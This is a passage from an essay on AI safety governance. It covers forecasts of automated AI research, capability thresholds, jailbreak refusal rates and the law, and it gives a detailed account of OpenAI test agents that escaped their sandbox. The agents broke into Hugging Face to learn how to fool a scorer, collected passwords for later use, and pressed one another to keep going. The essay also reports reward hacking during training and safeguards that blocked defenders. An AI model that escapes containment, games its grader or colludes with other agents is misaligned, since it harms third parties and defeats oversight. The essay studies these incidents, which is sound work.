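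OpenAI's data on actual work are more informative. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Their success rate was 79 per cent at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the improvement.

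Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue that popular forecasts are far too fast. He compares estimates of the longest tasks that the best models of September 2026 can complete 80% of the time. The estimate from benchmark trends is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. Benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, but much of a researcher's work is not like that.

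Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat a benchmark score as a measure of independent research. It gives less reason to doubt that agents could speed up research, because an agent that fails half the time can still save a lot of work if someone checks the results. Staff who trust their agents more may also give them harder jobs, which would hide some of the progress, a bias in the opposite direction from the one OpenAI mentions.

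People still supply most of the research ideas. Researchers credited humans with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, but said that some of those for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent. This fits LeCun's expectation that AI will work for a long time like diligent research assistants, with people deciding what to study. But even if he is right that language models are a dead end, such assistants could shorten the warning before superhuman AI arrives by helping researchers find their replacement.

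METR's assessments changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly because nobody had reported that Anthropic's model at the time, Opus 4.6, could automate any key area. The November report doesn't contradict this, because it covered newer models, but six months is a short time to organise a response. Warnings may also become less clear, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that METR is struggling to measure the capabilities of public models with its tests.

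### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, responded to METR's report within days. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. It roughly defines this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group's forecasters, had previously put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50 per cent.

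They had already revised their forecasts earlier that year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly. The large change in November therefore rests heavily on METR's report, and OpenAI's more modest figures came out eight days after the forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

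The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80 per cent, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. LeCun said in April that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level AI.

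The two groups are forecasting different things. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, from law to teaching. An AI that could replace every researcher at Anthropic but was a mediocre lawyer would meet the other group's definition and not the institute's. The institute also surveyed its panel in April and May, before the attack on Hugging Face and METR's report. These differences explain part of the gap of more than 20 years, but much of it comes from disagreement about whether faster AI research quickly leads to AI that excels at everything else.

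### How much depends on the date

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a five-year research programme that begins now will finish too late. The priorities would then be work that produces results within months and ways to slow AI development, which many AI company employees asked for in July. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, there is time for slow theoretical work and for training new researchers, and money spent on emergency measures would probably have done more good elsewhere.

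But a late date doesn't by itself make it safe to wait. If a dangerous system arrives in 2050 and the first clear warning comes in 2048, $W$ is still only two years. LeCun's account of his field suggests that this could happen. He recalls that practically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used deep learning within 18 months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition. The underlying ideas had taken decades to mature, but companies adopted them quickly once they worked. Superhuman AI would be much harder to build than a speech recogniser, so the warning might be longer, but his argument needs a reason to expect that beyond the claim that superhuman AI won't arrive soon. Supporters of capability thresholds hope to get earlier warnings by testing for dangerous abilities as they develop.

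thezvi argues that a plan should work whether superhuman AI arrives in 2027 or much later. The best candidates are the kinds of research that survived the last change of design, such as finding reward hacking, and methods for containing and monitoring agents whatever is inside them. Much of this work also protects people from existing agents, so it is less open to the complaint that distant risks draw attention from current ones. LeCun's advice still holds for research that requires knowing how a superhuman system will represent the world or choose its actions. Most of that can wait until somebody has a design to examine.

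## The view that safeguards should rise with measured capability

Testing models for dangerous abilities is a middle course between preparing for superhuman AI now and waiting until somebody designs it. A developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for them, and strengthens its safeguards if the model has one. Most of the leading American AI companies have published such a policy, and these policies have led to restrictions on the most capable models of 2026. But the companies choose the thresholds, judge their own results and can change the rules. Many systems that hurt people also have abilities well below the thresholds.

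### From the first scaling policy to the Seoul commitments

The basic rule is that if a model has ability X, safeguard Y must be in place. Anthropic adopted the first well-known version, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed Anthropic's models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Anthropic would then need better protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights, and it promised to pause training if safety measures fell behind. It put off defining ASL-4 because nobody could yet describe such a model well.

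Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the idea a general name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to keep consumers from easily getting that help, and would delay the model if those safeguards weren't ready. The rule is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on when models will gain the ability. Someone who thinks no model ever will gives up little by promising safeguards for one that does. Karnofsky was not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

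At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and no outside body enforces them.

Anthropic's policy faced its first serious test a year later. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME that Claude Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) stated that the company could not rule out that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and Anthropic treated that uncertainty as a reason to apply the ASL-3 safeguards.

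Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Section 2* of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a move from yes-or-no thresholds to judgements of overall risk. Thresholds still matter under the new policy, but crossing one is less decisive than it used to be. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it considers its models' capabilities and safeguards together.

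### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model at that level.

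A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web file. It also found a way to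 give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

This is strong evidence for the first condition, though whether it covers "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's published examples involve browsers and an operating system, not power stations or banks. OpenAI could have kept Astra at High on that basis, but it chose the more cautious reading.

OpenAI then had to protect against criminals who use the model and against the model's own unauthorised actions. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If ten attempts each had an independent 91.5 per cent chance of refusal, the chance that at least one would succeed is

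$$1-0.915^{10}\approx 0.59$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and an account that keeps trying attracts attention. OpenAI also uses separate programs called classifiers to screen for abuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI didn't rely on refusals. It initially gave access for advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

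The case also shows that a threshold can give months of warning. OpenAI had released the first model it treated as High in February, so about seven months passed between the two levels. Research that takes longer still has to start early, but tests can show which abilities it should address first.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and weapons old and new

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that might cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity is the main limit on novel weapons.

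Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's tests found only modest differences between it and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most capable model until then, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

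Treating a model as CB-1 is partly a precaution. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models but couldn't rule out a large one, and newer models are more capable. If Anthropic waited for a trial to prove that a model helps people build weapons, the model would be on sale for months before the results came in.

The CB-2 judgement is harder to assess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes tests such as designing RNA sequences and predicting whether an altered virus shell can still package its genetic material. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, but held this view "with some uncertainty". In 2025, uncertainty about ASL-3 had been enough for Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. The two decisions may be consistent, since Anthropic reached a conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but couldn't reach one in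 2025. Still, outsiders can't easily tell how much uncertainty leads Anthropic to strengthen safeguards.

### Capability sets the urgency, and access often supplies the safeguard

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with safeguards that block certain work in biology and computer security. It relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1, which only vetted people and organisations can use. A capability test of the underlying model gives the same result for both, so the difference in safeguards depends entirely on who is using the model.

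Opus 5.5 works in a similar way. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), it passes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic plans to give more security professionals fuller access once it has verified their identities, and biologists can apply to a separate programme. These access rules are close to what people who put safety in the deployment context recommend, which is to decide what a user may do based on who the user is. Supporters of thresholds use the model's ability to decide when such checks are worth the trouble.

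How strict safeguards are also depends on more than the need for them. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology. The model hadn't become less capable, but Anthropic had learned more about the harm done by refusing innocent requests, which a capability test doesn't measure.

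The rule can also influence what developers build, since a company that wants to avoid burdensome safeguards has a reason to leave out a dangerous ability. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Anthropic chose not to train that model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 was worse at stringing together attacks, so Anthropic could give it classifiers that interrupted users much less often. thezvi doubted that this approach would work for long, and two months later Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Anthropic kept Opus 5's cyber rules for the new model but enforced them with a wider safety margin.

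In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's cyber abilities, although no threshold in its scaling policy required it to, according to *Section 1* of the same outside summary. This was one of the most important restrictions of the year. The decision was probably right, but it depended on the judgement of the people in charge, which written rules were supposed to make less important.

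### What the law measures

The European Union's AI Act bases its rules on both use and capability. A system is high-risk if it serves certain purposes, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. The high-risk rules can therefore apply to a small program that ranks job applicants but not to a frontier model that summarises meeting minutes.

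General-purpose models have separate rules, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" because their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. For a typical language model, a good estimate of the total is

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses about $9\times10^{24}$ operations and falls just below the line. With 120 billion weights, it would use about $1.1\times10^{25}$ and fall above it.

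California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, sets its line ten times higher and puts heavier duties on companies with large revenues.

| Rule | How it selects | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Use | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU, high-risk AI in regulated products | Use | From 2 August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Capability, presumed above $10^{25}$ operations | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
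| California, frontier developers | More than $10^{26}$ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Since 1 January 2026 |

An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed both EU dates for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported that month. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The EU is therefore applying its capability test well before most of its rules on use. But the amendment also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which take effect sooner, on 2 December 2026.

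Illinois's SB 315 also selects developers by revenue. Revenue is easy to check and identifies companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it measures a model's danger even less directly than computing power does. A start-up with little income could train a model more dangerous than a rich company's chatbot.

Computing power has a similar weakness, because the amount needed to train a language model to a given level of performance keeps falling. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that it halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took $10^{25}$ operations to train could be matched two years later with only about $1.25\times10^{24}$, well below the European threshold. Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses while it answers, which can greatly improve its results.

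Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators need some way to decide who must run the expensive tests. A developer can estimate training compute before the model exists, whereas nobody can test what a model will be able to do until it is finished. The EU also lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and lets the European Commission designate models below it. This is a good defence of compute as a first filter, but it works only if regulators revise the threshold and use their power to designate smaller models. Otherwise the filter will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year.

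### Companies as judges of their own models

The company policies test for the abilities themselves, which avoids the problem of proxies, but the company that wants to sell the model also sets the test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. A revision can make a threshold clearer without making it easier to stay below, but the company still decides on changes that could benefit it.

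Judgement matters most where tests no longer work. thezvi complains that Anthropic's models now score so highly on its autonomy tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, and the company has to rely on impressions. He had made a similar criticism in February in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he agreed with the decision to release that model but argued that the process behind it was breaking down. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, points to a dependence on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of dated from May, three months before the model's release.

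Developers can answer that few outsiders have the staff or access to do better, and that they invite some to evaluate models before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and a company called Frontier Design as pre-release evaluators. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reached conclusions that cost them money. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

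These are reasons to think the companies take their thresholds seriously, but not reasons to let them make the final judgement. A biased judgement is most likely when a model is close to a threshold and the evidence is unclear, as it is with CB-2. Agreed public standards would help, but they hardly exist yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and clear red lines for loss of control, among the problems researchers need to solve. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of the companies that already use their own thresholds.

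Safety engineers have a broader objection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for frontier AI that rest on a developer's failure to find problems at the time of deployment. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one step among many. On the paper's account, a result below a threshold would be one piece of evidence in a safety argument about a particular use. Engineers would begin that argument before they build the system and keep revising it until they retire the system. This would take much more work than applying a threshold, and is hard to do for a general-purpose model with millions of different uses.

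### When a promise becomes expensive

A conditional promise requires little of a company until the condition is met. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the February 2026 version of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already written in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

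Anthropic argues in its defence that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead, which could leave everyone worse off, so its Risk Reports pair its own safeguards with recommendations for the whole industry. The argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Every leading company can also make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. An if-then commitment was supposed to help with this problem by getting companies to agree on a condition before any of them had a lead to protect.

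The companies haven't entirely ignored their policies. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and held back its largest run until 28 August. But it acted after an incident, when Astra was close to the Critical level, so this is weak evidence of what a threshold would achieve by itself. A two-week pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than one that lasts until a hard research problem is solved.

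Law can make it harder for developers to quietly drop their safety commitments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days if they materially change it. The law leaves most of the framework's contents to the developers, so they can still weaken it.

### Systems below every threshold

Access controls also become less effective when other developers catch up. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability, and report that such models are involved in many incidents of misuse. If that gap holds for hacking, the restrictions on Astra give defenders a year at most before people can download a similarly capable model.

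Many other systems will never reach a threshold. The hospital sepsis tool couldn't have helped anyone build a weapon, and a chatbot can reinforce a lonely user's delusions without being good at hacking. Supporters of thresholds can fairly reply that thresholds are meant for catastrophes and that other rules should cover the rest. Anthropic's system cards include tests on child safety, self-harm and bias, which it runs on models whether or not they are near CB-2.

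The reply works only where those other rules exist. In Europe, the Act's duties for hiring systems don't begin until December 2027. Until then, a job applicant wrongly rejected by such a system has to rely mainly on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

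## The view that the main work must come before release

Developers usually run capability tests on a model that is nearly finished. Some researchers think this is too late to start on safety, because a developer can lose control of a model while still training or testing it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which showed that a model can do harm before it is released. It is less clear how much of the safety work must come before release, because the attack also depended on weak isolation and on safeguards that OpenAI had switched off.

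### Why rules for ordinary products may not suit AI

Korzekwa (2023) sets out the argument in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts. He describes a common kind of policy in which a company builds a system, someone evaluates it, and it is either released or sent back for more work. This suits most products. A faulty brake line, for example, poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road.

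Korzekwa thinks the policy fails for advanced AI, partly because nobody can reliably tell from tests how a finished system will behave later. In one of his examples, a researcher simulated evolving organisms and used a separate test environment to remove any that reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stopped reproducing there.

He also argues that AI can do harm before anyone sells it. A system that makes plans and uses information about the wider world may try to reach things outside its test environment by finding a security flaw or persuading an employee to help. This warning looks much less speculative now than it did in February 2023, when one of his examples was a game-playing program that exploited a bug to raise its score.

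The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that a model can be dangerous even if it is never released. A developer may create a dangerous model by accident, or on purpose for a safety experiment, and decide to keep it private. Somebody could still steal the weights or release them by mistake, and a dishonest employee could misuse the model without stealing it.

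The centre, a European think tank, gives the example of Meta's LLaMA model, whose weights leaked in 2023. Meta had already shared the weights with outside researchers when somebody posted them online, so this isn't a pure case of harm before release. The centre also cites a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. The centre uses the crash to illustrate the pressure of competition, but it also shows that harm can occur before release, because Uber was still testing the car.

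The centre considers tests before release necessary but insufficient. It wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. Korzekwa is more cautious and doesn't propose an alternative, because he isn't sure what would work. He thinks a good policy will plausibly include some rules like those for products.

### What has to happen early

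The claim that models can do harm before release mainly supports safeguards inside AI companies, such as isolation, monitoring and limits on who may use a model. It does not settle whether a company should change the model itself or the environment it runs in.

Some people also want early work because release can make certain harms irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations notes that removing a model's safety training can cost as little as $200. This is a strong reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing its weights, but a much weaker reason to delay a model that stays on the developer's servers.

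Fixing faults early may also take less work. If training rewards a bad habit, a developer who notices in the first week may only have to correct a few tasks, whereas one who notices after release may have to retrain the model and repair the damage. But some faults are hard to find early, however much effort goes into looking. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and tried to seduce them, and people got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its launch. The centre cites both cases to show that tests before release miss things, but they are equally good evidence for watching closely after release.

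### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report describes it as a prototype that the company never intended to release and that only a few employees used. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and The Economist's *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* points out that OpenAI had already released that model earlier in July. The copies in the test, however, had fewer safeguards than the ones customers used.

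*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a message board the agents had improvised, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack.

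OpenAI missed several chances to prevent it, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. The technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file | Nothing at the time |
| Late May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but leaders of the security response did not grasp its importance |
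| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym | Staff on call advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service and knocked it out | Took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents got online again and set up a new message board | Nothing at the time |
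| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing at the time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents | Connected them to the attack on 20 July and told the public a day later |

The alert of 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's network. If the agents had not been active in that network, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise what had happened. Hugging Face would probably have worked it out eventually, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

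Hugging Face suffered the most harm. The agents ran commands on 41 of its machines, gained administrator control over part of its systems, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and misused an account at another firm that OpenAI doesn't name. They compromised OpenAI's research systems as well, but OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, judged the immediate consequences limited, but warned that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm.

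### What the agents were trying to do

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early accounts said they had broken in to steal the test answers, but Wijk and colleagues reached this different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. They soon found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but believed the scorer would reject answers they hadn't obtained in the intended way.

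OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, though it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check the agents were worried about, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they don't appear to have had a grand plan of their own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents did more than cheat on a test. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and joined in anyway. Some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. OpenAI found others that had stopped working on their tasks and were collecting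 passwords and access because these might be useful later. This is fairly close to what Korzekwa had predicted, although the agents' aims remained tied to the test.

The outside investigation was narrow. The three investigators accepted no payment, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits more frightening than the attack. The investigators did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the public has only OpenAI's word for how training contributed. Those incidents matter most to anyone who thinks safety work should start early.

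### Other incidents, and the pauses that followed

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic found the three cases only when it reviewed 141,006 runs, according to the design company ZURB. That is about one in 47,000, but a company that runs this many tests will see rare events. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

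Models can also cause trouble before release, when a company's own staff use them for work. On 20 July, a day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model for long tasks had repeatedly escaped its sandbox. Enterprise DNA, a business-technology site, reports that this was the model credited with disproving an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture in May. OpenAI stopped employees from using it, rebuilt the safeguards, and restored limited access.

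On 25 July, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model responsible and of models derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its frontier models, which led to the two-week pause it announced in August. Rules that apply only when a model is sold would not have required any of these steps.

### Bad isolation or bad training

Many security specialists see the July attack as a failure of containment. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating such tests as carefully as analysts isolate live malware, with no access to the internet or real passwords. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, calls the attack a major security failure that OpenAI turned into publicity, though he thinks its implications are real. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack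 of HuggingFace*, stresses that OpenAI had disabled safeguards that might have prevented the attack. Although he is a well-known sceptic about language models, he thinks it should be a wake-up call.

OpenAI's later experiments support these critics. Running agents with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

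A 100-fold reduction may still be too small for a company that runs so many agents. If one per cent of 20,000 agents would attack an outside system, the reduction would cut their number from 200 to two. In July one agent set up the main message board, and hundreds of others then used it.

Isolation also gets harder as models improve. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, and within three days the agents had found another way out. Olson points out in *OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face* that a sandbox is software and has bugs, which models are getting better at finding. OpenAI could have isolated the tests much better than it did, but it would have to improve the isolation again with every new model.

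There is evidence that training contributed too. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more during one of the research model's training runs. Training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high score.

The attack only partly supports the claim that early fixes take less effort. OpenAI might have noticed the behaviour in May by reviewing the training run, with far less effort than an international investigation and a halt to training. But it found the behaviour with monitoring methods that it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Better instructions, which a company can add at the last minute, also did a lot to suppress the behaviour. A sensible developer would fix problems early and add instructions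 too, since somebody who steals the weights can run the model without the instructions.

### Whether a test is a deployment

The ExploitGym test had every element of a deployment context. The users were OpenAI's researchers, who wanted to measure hacking ability. The agents could run code and install software, under weaker checks than OpenAI applies to its customers. Kwon and Casper wouldn't count the test as internal deployment, because their definition excludes prototypes and systems that do no real work, but the repairs Hugging Face had to make didn't depend on whether the model that attacked it was a prototype or a product.

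If a test counts as a deployment context, much of the dispute with people who think safety depends on how a model is used disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor can agree that the test needed tighter permissions and closer monitoring, because they already want defences where attacks happen. Korzekwa can agree that the surroundings mattered. They would still differ over laws that restrict which models companies may build. Starting safety work earlier also doesn't help with the phishing email, because the text itself is harmless.

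OpenAI seems to have treated testing a model as something less than using it. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi quotes Booth's finding that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. California law has a similar gap. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

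Product rules would apply to two of the three settings in the opening example, the office summariser and the help-desk agent, because other people buy or use them. The rules might miss the laboratory coding agent, which is the riskiest of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol had its full safeguards when it answered customers, but fewer in a laboratory full of shared systems it could damage.

The important date for the laboratory agent is when it first gets tools and a connection to other systems, which may be months before release. Someone should decide at that point whether it is safe to proceed, and have the authority to stop it later. In June, OpenAI's staff knew that the agents were misusing an internal service and let the test continue.

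The example assumed that the agent's input came from researchers and from whatever it downloaded, but in the July attack other agents were also a major influence. When one agent hesitated because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The example also assumed that outsiders would hear of a breach only if the firm told them, but Hugging Face discovered this one before OpenAI did.

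### What early restriction costs

Early restrictions slow research. The Economist reports that OpenAI accepted stricter controls after the attack, even though they reduced "research velocity". Restrictions also delay any benefits of the research, and a company may fall behind if it is the only one to accept them. ZURB reports that Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI thinks companies won't pay for serious isolation "until they're forced to". If she is right, every leading company should be made to pay for it, so that none falls behind by being careful.

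Some restrictions would hinder safety research. OpenAI switched off safeguards to find out how dangerous its models could be, and capability thresholds depend on that kind of test. If such tests were banned, developers would have to guess how dangerous their models are. Better isolation is the obvious alternative, but it would limit agents' access to software packages, which OpenAI had let them install because many tasks require them. That drawback seems acceptable when a test is meant to measure how well a model can break into computer systems.

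Limits on who may use a model can also hurt defenders. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) describes how Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company's staff instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, to piece together about 17,600 recorded events. Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The incident also complicates the argument against publishing weights, since the victim relied on weights that nobody can recall.

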